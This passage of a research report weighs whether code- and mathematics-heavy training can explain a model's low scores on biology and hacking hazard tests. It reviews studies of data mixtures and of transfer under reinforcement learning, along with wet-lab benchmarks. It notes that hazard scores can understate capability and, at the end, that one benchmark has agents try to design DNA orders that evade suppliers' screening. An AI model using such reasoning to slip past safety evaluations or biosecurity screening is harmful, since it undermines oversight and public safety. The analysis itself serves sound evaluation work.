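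The two laws give different predictions for subjects with very small shares of the mixture, probably including laboratory biology. Under Ye's law, cutting a subject's share from a thousandth to zero barely changes the exponent, so the predicted error stays almost the same. In Dai and Zheng's formula, the second term grows without limit as the subject's tokens approach zero. Ye and colleagues rejected formulas of that kind because real models still have moderate errors on subjects missing from the mixture. Dai and Zheng had to exclude mixtures with a share of zero when they fitted their formula. Ye's three-subject experiment varied the shares in steps of an eighth, so it provides little evidence about a subject that makes up a thousandth.

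Another experiment suggests that a model can learn almost nothing from data that makes up a small share of its training mixture until that share passes a threshold. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, wrote short biographies of 320,000 invented people and mixed them with educational web text. They tested whether models could complete sentences about details such as each person's birthplace and employer. A 70-million-parameter model remembered almost nothing when biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the mixture, and began to improve only above 30%. Longer training didn't help at a 20% share, where accuracy stayed near zero even though the model saw each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, because below the threshold the model reduces its error more by using its weights for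 web text than for biographies.

This supports the developer's explanation, because it shows that a model can be trained on a fact thousands of times without learning it. But the threshold falls as models grow, and 70 million parameters is tiny. The threshold also depends on how many facts are spread over a given number of tokens. When Gu and colleagues kept only a random part of the specialised data, so that each remaining fact appeared more often, models memorised far more. A developer who repeats a few laboratory manuals many times could therefore teach a model more than one who includes a huge, varied collection that takes up the same share of the training data.

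### Adding and removing code

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tested the effect of code on models with 374 million parameters. They mixed English web text with code from GitHub in two ways, and trained five models on each mixture from different random starting points. In the *competitive* design, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens and varied the share of code from zero to 90%, so more code meant less English. In the *additive* design, they trained every model on the same 132 billion tokens of English, plus up to 132 billion tokens of code.

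Performance on some tests of general knowledge and language fell as the share of code rose, in both designs. The additive result is more informative because those models saw no less English, so their decline can't be due to reduced exposure to it. It could be due to code and English competing for the models' capacity. Code did improve the models' ability to turn sentences into logical formulas and to do multi-digit arithmetic, though arithmetic performance in the competitive design peaked at 40–50% code.

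There are reasons to be cautious about the decline in knowledge. The models did badly even on very easy questions, such as how many legs horses have. Petty and colleagues also found the affected tasks by searching a large collection for negative trends, and some tasks will get worse by chance. Across all the multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, code had no statistically significant effect on the average (p = 0.10) or the lower quartile (p = 0.74), but it significantly raised the upper quartile. The evidence that code helps with some things is therefore better than the evidence that it does broad damage.

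Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a much larger scale in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, using a corpus of about ten trillion tokens. They removed either the code or the mathematics and added more of everything else to keep the total amount of training the same. They counted only standalone programs without comments or explanations as code, so they kept text that mixes code with prose, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages.

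Their main finding was that training on code made the model worse at mathematics. The model trained on code scored 14% lower on average across the mathematics tests than the one that wasn't. These percentages are relative, so a fall from 50 to 43 would count as 14%. It scored 23% lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, but almost the same on simple word problems. A developer who wants a model that is strong in both code and mathematics may therefore have to trade one for the other beyond a certain point.

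Zhao and colleagues also trained four smaller variants, and individual results varied a lot between models. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, code lowered the main model's score by 47% but raised the score of all four variants. The decline on MATH appeared in every variant. The table gives results for the two variants of standard design, with one billion and five billion parameters. MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and ARC consists of school science questions. The "cost" is the difference in log-odds, calculated here from the published scores.

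| Test | 1B with code | 1B without code | Cost | 5B with code | 5B without code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 33.9% | 39.5% | 0.24 | 52.0% | 53.8% | 0.07 |
| MMLU-STEM | 29.6% | 35.3% | 0.26 | 45.9% | 48.6% | 0.11 |
| ARC-Easy | 34.0% | 47.4% | 0.56 | 75.0% | 78.8% | 0.22 |
| ARC-Challenge | 28.5% | 36.3% | 0.36 | 58.3% | 61.0% | 0.11 |
| MATH | 22.8% | 25.6% | 0.15 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 0.31 |

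Code lowered every score in the table, which supports the direction of the effect in premise 2 but gives little support for its size. In the five-billion-parameter model, the loss on the knowledge tests was between 0.07 and 0.22, while GLM-5.2's apparent deficit in hacking was 0.7 with the public tests alone and 0.4 once PortBench was included. The loss on the knowledge tests was also smaller in the larger model, as the capacity theory would predict, though two models can't establish a trend. The one-billion-parameter model scored not far above guessing on several of these tests, so its figures are especially rough. Zhao and colleagues describe the effects on knowledge as smaller and less consistent than those on mathematics. In the two mixture-of-experts variants, which use only some of their weights for each token, the published MMLU scores are slightly higher with code than without.

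Mathematics data seems to do even less harm to general knowledge. The five-billion-parameter model scored 52.0% on MMLU with mathematics in its training data and 52.3% without. With mathematics, its MMLU-STEM score was slightly higher (45.9% against 45.3%), but its ARC-Easy score was lower (75.0% against 77.8%). This experiment therefore gives little support to a developer's claim that a focus on mathematics explains a model's weakness in biology.

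Other evidence suggests that code can make scientific text more useful for training. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared 52 open-weight models with known training mixtures, ranging from 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They estimated whether training on two subjects together helped models more or less than the sum of their separate effects. A positive coefficient means that a model trained on the pair behaves as if it had trained on more data. The strongest positive pairings were code with science (+2.55) and code with mathematics (+2.40), while the clearest negative pairing was mathematics with books.

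This evidence is weaker in one respect, because Hamidieh and colleagues mostly compared existing models, which differ in many ways besides their mixtures. To test their estimates, they trained new models on mixtures that should be good or bad for three tasks. The good mixture beat the bad one every time, but these models had at most 150 million parameters, and the tasks were programming, mathematics and following instructions. A large pairing coefficient also doesn't mean every test benefits, because the effect depends on how useful each of the two subjects is for that test. Still, the evidence gives reviewers a reason to ask what else was in a "code-heavy" mixture, since the code may have helped if the mixture also contained plenty of scientific text.

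### When the data comes in

An earlier study seemed to show that code improves factual knowledge. In *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025, first released in 2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. Their main result was that code raised scores on two sets of trivia questions by about 4% relative to a model trained only on text.

That result came from a particular schedule, in which the winning model trained first on equal parts of code and text and then on a mixture with 90% text. When Aryabumi and colleagues trained models from scratch on a constant mixture, knowledge fell as the share of code rose. Compared with a model that saw no code, the decline was 3.4% with 25% code, 31% with 75%, and 86% with only code. The study's results therefore match those of Petty and colleagues when the designs are similar.

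The order of training probably explains much of the difference. The winning model did better than the text-only model even though it saw only about 280 billion tokens of text, compared with 400 billion for the text-only model. Both trained on 400 billion tokens in total. A model that kept the even mixture throughout did much worse on trivia than the one that switched to text. Early code may have taught general skills, and the later text may have supplied the facts. But the winning model trained in two phases and the text-only model in one, so the schedule itself could also have had some effect.

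The definition of code also matters. Aryabumi and colleagues counted markup such as Markdown and HTML as a kind of code, and these files contain a lot of ordinary prose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could account for some of the benefits earlier studies attributed to code. In their own experiment, they kept such mixed text whether or not they removed the programs. When a developer says that a model was trained on 40% code, a reviewer should ask whether that figure includes documentation and web pages.

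Developers who use mid-training often finish with extra code and mathematics, which is roughly the reverse of the schedule that performed best. Still, a moderate amount of late code doesn't seem to harm other knowledge. Aryabumi and colleagues ended one model's training with 40 billion tokens of high-quality data, 20% of it code, and its trivia score rose by 10%. With no code in this final stage, the score rose by 3%.

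Switching entirely to code is riskier than mixing some in. Liu and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models and then fine-tuned them on Python. After fine-tuning, a model that had seen no code before that stage had an error of 5.247 on general web text. The error was 5.104 for a model given 20% code from an early point in pretraining, and 5.373 for one switched late to nothing but code. Their mid-training results show no sign that mathematics harms science. The mathematics mixture had the lowest error of all (3.257) on the science questions described earlier, though the margin is too small to mean much.

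Early exposure also seems to protect knowledge from later training. *Mix Early, Forget Less* found that models forgot less of a subject during later training if it made up a few percent of the pretraining mixture than if they saw it only after pretraining. So leaving biology out of the last rounds of training doesn't necessarily erase what a model learned at the start.

### Share and absolute amount

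Developers usually describe data mixtures in percentages, which can mislead when the size of the corpus also changes. If biology falls from 2% of a 5-trillion-token corpus to 0.5% of a 20-trillion-token corpus, its share drops by three quarters, but the new model still trains on 100 billion tokens of biology, the same amount as its predecessor.

Dai and Zheng's formula can be used to work out what happens next. The second term depends only on $D\,r_i$, so it doesn't change. For the first term, if all subjects have the same exponent $b$ and the model is large, capacity reaches a depth of roughly

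$$x_i \propto N\, r_i^{\,1/(b+1)}$$

where $N$ is the model's capacity. (This assumes that the rest of the mixture stays about the same, which is reasonable when biology is a small part of it.) With $b = 1$, cutting the share to a quarter halves the depth. If the new model is also four times larger, the depth doubles overall, and the formula predicts that the new model knows more biology than the old one. If the model stays the same size, it knows less. That matches Petty's additive design, in which knowledge declined although the amount of English stayed constant.

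So a reviewer would need to know the share, the total number of tokens and the size of the model. A low share can still be a large amount of data, and Gu's biographies show that a model can learn nothing from heavy exposure when the share is too low for its size. Hamidieh's law also depends on both the share and the absolute amount.

Category labels also may not show how much text a pretraining mixture contains on a subject. According to Gu and colleagues, Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the pretraining tokens for OLMo 2, an open model family. But a fact from Wikipedia can also appear in news articles, blogs and textbooks. Similarly, a mixture with no "biology" category may contain a great deal of biology under "web" or "books". Category shares also don't measure the quality of the text. When Zhao and colleagues replaced part of their mathematics data with more structured worked solutions,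 without changing the total share, mathematics scores rose by 18% on average.

Extra code and mathematics can also create a domain gap by raising a model's general score while leaving its biology ability unchanged. The developer's explanation could then be correct, but it would support a weaker safety claim, because the model would be as capable in biology as the previous one.

### From trivia to laboratory methods

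These experiments used trivia, school science and exam questions. None tested whether a model could rescue a failed cell culture or spot a missing step in a protocol. There are arguments for expecting either a larger or a smaller effect on laboratory methods.

The effect on practical knowledge could be larger than MMLU scores suggest, because practical details are rare. A school science fact appears on thousands of web pages, while a trick for getting a particular virus to grow might appear in three papers. If competition for capacity removes the rarest items first, a model could lose the trick and keep the school science.

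On the other hand, troubleshooting an experiment also takes reasoning, which code seems to improve. In Aryabumi's constant mixtures, 25% code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by 3.4% and lowered trivia scores by the same percentage. A model's score on a laboratory test that depends on both could easily stay the same. The effect also depends heavily on whether the developer kept the scientific papers. A mixture can be heavy in code and mathematics because the developer removed biology papers, or because it removed advertisements and duplicate web pages.

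It is also uncertain how well these results apply to larger models. The largest standard model in Zhao's experiment had five billion parameters. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) tested mixtures on models with up to 55 billion parameters, but those use only 1.2 billion of them for each token. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) explains that methods that choose mixtures with small models often assume the same mixture is best for large ones. Gu's thresholds show how this assumption can fail, since a small model may learn nothing from data that a larger one learns well. Frontier models have much more capacity, so the same mixture should push out less of their knowledge, and the facts they do lose would probably be very rare.

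These results also mostly come from models tested before post-training, and reinforcement learning could widen or narrow a gap left by pretraining. Ordinary amounts of code in pretraining seem able to explain a deficit of a few percentage points in factual knowledge. The large declines came from extreme mixtures, with 75% code or more. A developer whose model has a large gap in biology knowledge would therefore need to show either that its mixture was that extreme or that it had removed most of the biology from the pretraining data.

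## What reinforcement learning in one subject carries to another

Ordinary pretraining mixtures seem to explain only small gaps, so a developer with a larger gap to explain will probably point to post-training too. It could say that the model practised code and mathematics during reinforcement learning but never biology or hacking. This explains a low hazard score only if practice in one subject does little for the others. *Transfer* is an improvement in one subject caused by training in another. Researchers have measured it many times since 2025, mostly on small open models, and the results depend heavily on which subjects they pair.

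### How practice changes a model

Most of these experiments use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or a close relative of it. The model receives a task and writes several separate attempts, often eight or sixteen. A grader gives each attempt a reward, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. As Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, set it out, attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ has the *advantage*

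$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the passing attempts a little more likely and the tokens in the failures a little less likely, with a limit on how far it can push any probability in one step. It repeats this on new tasks, usually for hundreds of steps.

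So the model learns only from tasks it already solves some of the time. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate that this wastes 43% of groups on a task the model solves one time in ten, and 66% on a task it solves one time in twenty. Partial credit helps. When Li and colleagues trained a model on hard logic puzzles, training collapsed under an all-or-nothing reward, but a reward for each correct cell let the model start learning. Still, reinforcement learning can do very little with a model that learned almost nothing about a subject in pretraining, which counts in favour of premise 2.

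### Which subjects are cheap to grade

Reinforcement learning requires many graded attempts. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a model on each of five subjects. Each copy made 614,400 attempts over 300 steps, with 128 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task. Paying experts to mark that many would be impractical, so developers favour subjects where a program can mark the answers.

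Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built a training set covering six subjects, whose answers had to be graded in different ways. The usual automatic checks worked for mathematics and code, but many science answers were too open-ended for them, so a small language model judged whether each one matched the reference answer. The science questions and their judge were both noisier, so Cheng and colleagues filtered the questions more strictly, keeping only 3,600 of 232,000, compared with about 54,000 of 162,000 mathematics problems.

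Reinforcement learning on science questions doesn't take too much compute to be practical. Wu and colleagues trained their larger model on 50,000 hard science questions in 523 GPU-hours, compared with 1,847 for mathematics. A developer who left science questions out of reinforcement learning probably did so by choice.

The same is true of hacking. A program can grade a capture-the-flag challenge just by comparing the submitted flag with the correct one, and the sixteen flags in ExploitBench would allow partial credit. Building the vulnerable systems takes skill and time, but so does building the coding tasks that developers already commission from experts.

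Reinforcement learning is slower for laboratory work because an attempt can't be graded until the cells produce a result. Mehta and colleagues trained their model in 108 rounds of 128 attempts, with each round starting only after the previous one finished. If each attempt were a three-day experiment, the same training would need 13,824 experiments and take 324 days, even with 128 experiments running at once.

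A developer who wanted to train these skills would therefore use a substitute for physical experiments. It could reward correct answers to written questions about laboratory work, have a model mark protocols against an expert's checklist, or use a simulated laboratory like the one in which Sequitur Research tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers already use expert checklists as rewards for other open-ended work. With any of these substitutes, the model learns only what the grader can detect, so a protocol that satisfies a checklist may still fail in the laboratory. But physical experiments are the only part of biology that can't be graded automatically, and a hazard test made of written questions or simulations doesn't include them.

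### Transfer on written tests

Cheng and colleagues trained copies of two base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 examples from a single subject, then tested every copy on all six subjects. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the model had trained on something else. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a program will output) mostly rose only with training in the same subject. Cheng and colleagues suspect the difference arises because the models had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining. Even in those subjects, most of the transfer was to easy tests, and scores on competition mathematics and recent programming problems rose much less.

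If they are right, a developer can't treat pretraining and post-training as independent explanations for a model's weakness in biology. A model pretrained on plenty of biology should improve at it somewhat through reinforcement learning in other subjects, and only a model pretrained on very little should fail to improve.

Wu and colleagues tested more directly how training on code affects performance in science. They started from two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, that had already been through post-training. The table shows how many percentage points each trained copy gained or lost on four tests: AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (science), LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) and BFCL v3 (using software tools). The first figure in each cell is for the smaller model and the second is for the larger.

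| Subject practised | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v5 | BFCL v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5.3 / +25.3 | +4.6 / +6.4 | +0.7 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.4 |
| Science | +4.3 / +4.5 | +5.0 / +6.5 | +0.7 / +1.2 | +0.3 / +0.2 |
| Code | +3.0 / +1.6 | +0.5 / +0.3 | +4.5 / +7.9 | +1.0 / −0.8 |
| Following instructions | −0.6 / +1.2 | +1.7 / +0.2 | −0.3 / −0.3 | −9.8 / −0.9 |
| Office tasks with tools | +1.4 / +2.0 | +1.2 / +0.6 | +0.6 / +0.2 | +8.3 / +6.3 |

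Training on mathematics improved science scores almost as much as training on science did, while training on code barely improved them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the three subjects reinforce one another, which seems to overstate how much code helps. The gain from mathematics may not carry over to biology, because GPQA, the science test, also covers physics and chemistry, where many questions involve calculation.

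These figures also allow a rough estimate of the gap. In log-odds, the code run raised the programming score by 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.32 in the larger one, but raised the science score by 0.02 or less. This creates a gap of about 0.2 to 0.3 without any loss of scientific ability. Adding the 0.07 to 0.22 that the five-billion-parameter model lost to code in pretraining brings the total to roughly 0.2 to 0.5. GLM-5.2's apparent hacking deficit was 0.4 with PortBench included and 0.7 without it, so a focus on code could account for the smaller deficit but probably not all of the larger one. The total is only a rough guide because it combines results from different models. Frontier developers also do far more than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, and the gap could grow well beyond this estimate if their coding scores keep rising while science stays flat.

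Some of the transfer in these studies is only a model learning how to format its answers. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained, on 5,000 examples from one subject at a time. Training on science raised its GPQA score by 27 points, and training on mathematics raised it by 9. But the model started at about 10%, below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, probably because it was failing to put its answers in a form the grader could read. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same model at 43.4% on GPQA Diamond before any reinforcement learning, higher than the 37% it reached in the other study after training on science.

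In Yin's experiment, reinforcement learning on 5,000 mathematics problems raised the model's HumanEval score from 58.5% to 82.9% and left its GPQA score unchanged at 43.4%. Training on questions from many subjects, mostly scientific and technical ones, lowered the GPQA score to 38.9%. Small changes on GPQA don't mean much, though, because scores ranged from 41.9% to 49.0% when Yin and colleagues trained the model on chat prompts and varied only the model that supplied the rewards.

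Format problems can also make practice in one subject look harmful to others. Li and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,000 coding problems. The base version's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 56.4% to 50.8%, while the version that had already learned to follow instructions improved from 69.0% to 72.0%. Li and colleagues read the base version's answers and found that it had picked up the rigid format of the coding data, so the grader often couldn't find its answers to other questions. In another experiment, a model scored 73.2% on MATH500 with the prompt template from its training and 1.8% with a different one. If a hazard test uses an unfamiliar template, a model trained on a narrow set of tasks could fail it for reasons unrelated to its skill in biology or hacking.

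The order of training matters too. In the study by Yang, Wang and colleagues, a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 25.4% on GPQA, no better than guessing. Training on science alone gave 38.3%, and training on mathematics and then science gave 40.8%. Training on mathematics last can hide scientific ability that earlier training brought out. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing all six subjects, which worked about as well for each subject as training on that subject alone.

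The evidence of broad transfer is better for abstract skills. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used programs to generate unlimited puzzles of more than a hundred kinds. A 3-billion-parameter model that practised only algorithmic puzzles went from 24% to 53% on algebra and from 1% to 23% on geometry. But *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open models that were strong in mathematics and found that only some had carried their gains into other subjects. The difficulty of the practice problems may be one reason. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the harder mathematics problems, the model scored 21.7% rather than 15.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, but 73.1% rather than 82.3% on HumanEval, a coding test.

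### Transfer on long tasks

Written tests leave out much of what coding agents practise, such as planning, running commands and checking results over many steps. Mehta and colleagues studied this kind of practice by training a much larger model, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Of these, 1,000 required changing a real piece of software, and 700 required producing a result from the command line. The reward was the share of hidden tests passed, but it dropped to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before.

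The model improved on all six outside benchmarks it was tested on, by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose command-line tasks include security and scientific computing. On SWE-Marathon, where the tasks are to build complete systems that take hours, it went from solving 1 task in 20 to solving 5 in 20.

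Mehta and colleagues then compared the model's work before and after training. On one benchmark, the median failed run before training had already passed 86% of the required tests. One task had 20 requirements, and the untrained model failed it because it put two functions in the wrong place. After training, the model met all 20. In another task, the untrained model decided that a two-dimensional physics problem was one-dimensional, then checked its program against data based on the same assumption. The trained model tested its program on a two-dimensional problem with a known exact solution. None of the training tasks involved equations of this kind. Mehta and colleagues conclude that what transferred was "a way of finishing work", and that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed.

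This reading of the cases they describe is plausible, but they chose those cases from tasks that the model newly solved, so they could have missed new kinds of failure. They ran each benchmark only once, and they work for Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks. All six benchmarks consist of computer work, so they provide little evidence about biology. An earlier result from the same group is more suggestive, because training on office work, with no software tasks, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%.

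*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents generalized better to unfamiliar settings when their training environments contained a lot of information and demanded more planning. Coding tasks in real software repositories have both features, which may explain why habits learned on them carry over well to other subjects.

### New knowledge or better habits

These results have two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may mainly teach the model habits of reasoning and finishing work, which it applies to knowledge it gained in pretraining. Or it may build a general skill that improves performance in almost every subject. A developer trying to keep a model weak in dangerous skills would prefer the first explanation, because it means the model could still have a large gap in its knowledge.

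A model can learn few facts from the grader. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, so the 614,400 attempts in each of Wu's runs delivered at most about 77 kilobytes, the size of a long article in plain text. The model can also learn something from the wording of the tasks, but this is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) transferred the gains from reinforcement learning into a second copy of the model whose weight changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible. The copy kept 84–97% of the performance, which shows how little a model needs to store. A change that small has no room for the contents of a virology textbook, although Zhu and colleagues were studying how well such models generalise and draw no conclusion about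 knowledge.

The habits seem to be concentrated in particular parts of an answer. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how uncertain a small model was about each token as it solved mathematics problems. It was most uncertain at words that steer the argument, and much more certain at tokens that state facts or complete a word. They then designed a training method that lets the model change freely at the steering words but very little at the factual ones, and it beat the standard method on mathematics and code. This fits the view that reinforcement learning changes habits more than knowledge, but the better results don't prove that ordinary training leaves factual knowledge unchanged.

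Giving the original model more attempts is another way to tell the readings apart. If it eventually solves the same problems, training has only made success more reliable. On competition mathematics, Wu's combined models clearly beat the original with one attempt per problem, but the difference disappeared with 32 attempts. Yin and colleagues, who started from a less developed model, found that the advantage lasted through 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that on one kind of logic puzzle, training let models solve problems that the original couldn't solve even with many attempts. Reinforcement learning can therefore build new skills, most clearly in subjects that pretraining neglected, but in these studies the model had to practise those subjects directly.

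Reinforcement learning can improve a model's recall of facts outside its training questions, so knowledge is less fixed than the habits interpretation suggests. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for answering trivia questions correctly, without letting them reason first. No test question asked about a fact from the training questions, yet the models' recall improved by about 27% in relative terms, and one model went from 30% to 46% on a set of real search queries. Most of the recovered facts were ones the model would occasionally produce before this training if asked the same question many times. The models didn't improve on SimpleQA, a much harder test where they started at around 4–5%.

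A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall. According to *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), training a model on rare facts helped it recall common ones it previously couldn't produce. A low score on a hazard test's factual questions is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the facts. Someone with access to the weights might raise a model's recall of biology by training it on ordinary trivia. The exception would be facts as obscure as those in SimpleQA, which the model may never have learned.

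### What to expect from a model trained mainly on code

Under both readings, a model trained this way should improve at long, tool-based tasks. It should get better at exploring unfamiliar software, testing an attack and fixing it when it fails, even if its developer never trained it on hacking tasks. In biology, it should get better at analysing data with code, designing DNA sequences with software, and keeping track of a long simulated workflow. Its performance should change little on questions that depend on recalling one rare fact.

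The two readings predict different results on hard questions that need reasoning but no tools, such as working out why an experiment failed from a written description. If reinforcement learning builds general skill, practice on code should raise scores on these questions. If it mostly builds working habits, scores should stay about the same unless the model already knows the likely causes. GPQA is the closest available test, and its near-zero gains from code support the habits reading. The larger gains from mathematics suggest that the general-skill reading is partly right for a model that practised both subjects.

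A reviewer should ask for the hazard score broken down by type of task. A model trained mainly on code could reasonably do poorly on obscure virology facts and well on simulated laboratory workflows. If the results are reversed, a lack of biology practice is a bad explanation, because training on code should have helped most with the workflows.

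## Wet-lab biology: written knowledge, practical know-how and agent tasks

A single biology score can combine skills that come from quite different training. A model that helps in a laboratory may have to recall a fact, work out why an experiment failed, read a photograph of a gel, design a piece of DNA with software, and guide a person or a robot through the physical work. Training that focuses on code should affect each of these skills differently. The last two columns of the table are inferences from the experiments on pretraining and reinforcement learning, none of which tested laboratory skills directly.

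| Part of the skill | Training that would supply it | Should a code-heavy model lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook knowledge | Pretraining on books, papers and web pages | Only the rarest facts, unless the developer removed biology text |
| Troubleshooting know-how | Pretraining on papers, forums and patents, plus practice in reasoning | In part, and more in the details than in the reasoning |
| Reading laboratory images | Training on images with text, including some from laboratories | Quite possibly |
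| Design work on a computer | Code in pretraining, and reinforcement learning with tools | No, it should be good at this |
| Physical work | Feedback from real experiments | Yes, but so should most other models |

### Knowledge and troubleshooting

The best-known test of practical know-how is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the pandemic-prevention organisation SecureBio. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. They cover methods that someone could misuse, but leave out material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

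SecureBio then gave virologists questions from the areas they said they knew best, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April 2026 scored 52.0%, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

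An average of 22.1% seems low for experts answering questions in their own field. Part of the reason is that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. Individual virologists were worse at finding that consensus than SecureBio had expected, while models were surprisingly good at it. SecureBio thinks this is because the know-how is scattered through papers, online forums and patents, and training on all of these gives a model the equivalent of conversations with hundreds of specialists.

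If that is right, a high share of code in pretraining is a poor explanation for a low score on this test. A developer who left out a large collection of biology papers would probably still have the forum posts and patents in its web text, and the model could learn much of the same know-how from them. The developer would probably have to filter biology out deliberately to produce a large gap.

When different kinds of knowledge compete for a model's capacity, the model should lose the rarest first. SecureBio's World-Class Bio comes close to testing this with 96 open-ended questions about things only a handful of specialists know. GPT-5.5 at first seemed to show such a loss. The version SecureBio tested in April scored 53.2%, below the older GPT-5.4's 57.2%, even though GPT-5.5 had set a record on the virology test. The difference is 0.16 in log-odds, about as much as extra code in pretraining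 could explain.

But GPT-5.4 had refused about 16% of the questions, and its 57.2% leaves those out, so the two scores don't cover the same questions. In its later report, SecureBio also gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. The apparent loss had disappeared within three months. OpenAI may have changed the model before release, or SecureBio may have run it in a different setup. In either case, a developer who had attributed the April score to the training data would have been wrong.

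### Images and decisions

Knowing what usually goes wrong in an experiment is of limited use to a model that misreads the results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese article on laboratory benchmarks, reports that the tasks come from real experiments and include gels, plates of bacterial colonies and microscope images. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 43.8% of the available points, although it had outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's written tests. GPT-6 Astra reached 66.7% but still made basic mistakes. In one counting task, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high.

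A model trained mostly on text and code could well be weak at interpreting images, so the developer's explanation is fairly believable here. It is also easy to check, because the Virology Capabilities Test has 101 questions without images and SecureBio reports a separate score for text-only questions. If a model does as well as expected on the text-only questions but poorly on those with images, the problem is probably the images. That would be only mildly reassuring, because a user with some training could describe the picture in words.

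AI agents seem to be worse at choosing the next experiment than at interpreting the last one. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built 20 tasks from real laboratory records, withheld the laboratory's decision, and graded each agent's answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on that decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Across the five agents tested, the pass rate was 47% on criteria about identifying what something is and 21% on criteria about choosing, committing or ranking. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

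These failures don't seem to come from missing knowledge. For five decisions that every agent had got wrong, Reilly and colleagues added one sentence pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without giving the answer. The model then got all five right, and its score on one task rose from 20% to 75%. They ran each of these tasks only once, and the hints helped with a large part of the problem, which is knowing where to look. But an experienced user might easily give the same help by asking a question. A developer who blamed the original scores on a lack of biology in training would have been wrong about the cause.

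The result also suggests that skills learned from coding transfer only partly to biology. Models seem to learn from long coding tasks to check and finish their work, but the best agent passed only 9% of the LabBench criteria on experiment design. A programmer can rerun a test in seconds and has little reason to choose carefully which one to run first, whereas a poor choice of experiment in biology can waste weeks.

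### Design work on a computer

Coding skill helps much more when the biology is done on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks. In the first, agents designed DNA fragments that a supplier could make and that would join into a longer sequence. In the second, they wrote code for a liquid-handling robot. In the third, they tried to design orders that would get past the software that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. For comparison, biologists had up to five hours for each task. They had a doctorate or equivalent experience, and at least two years of Python.

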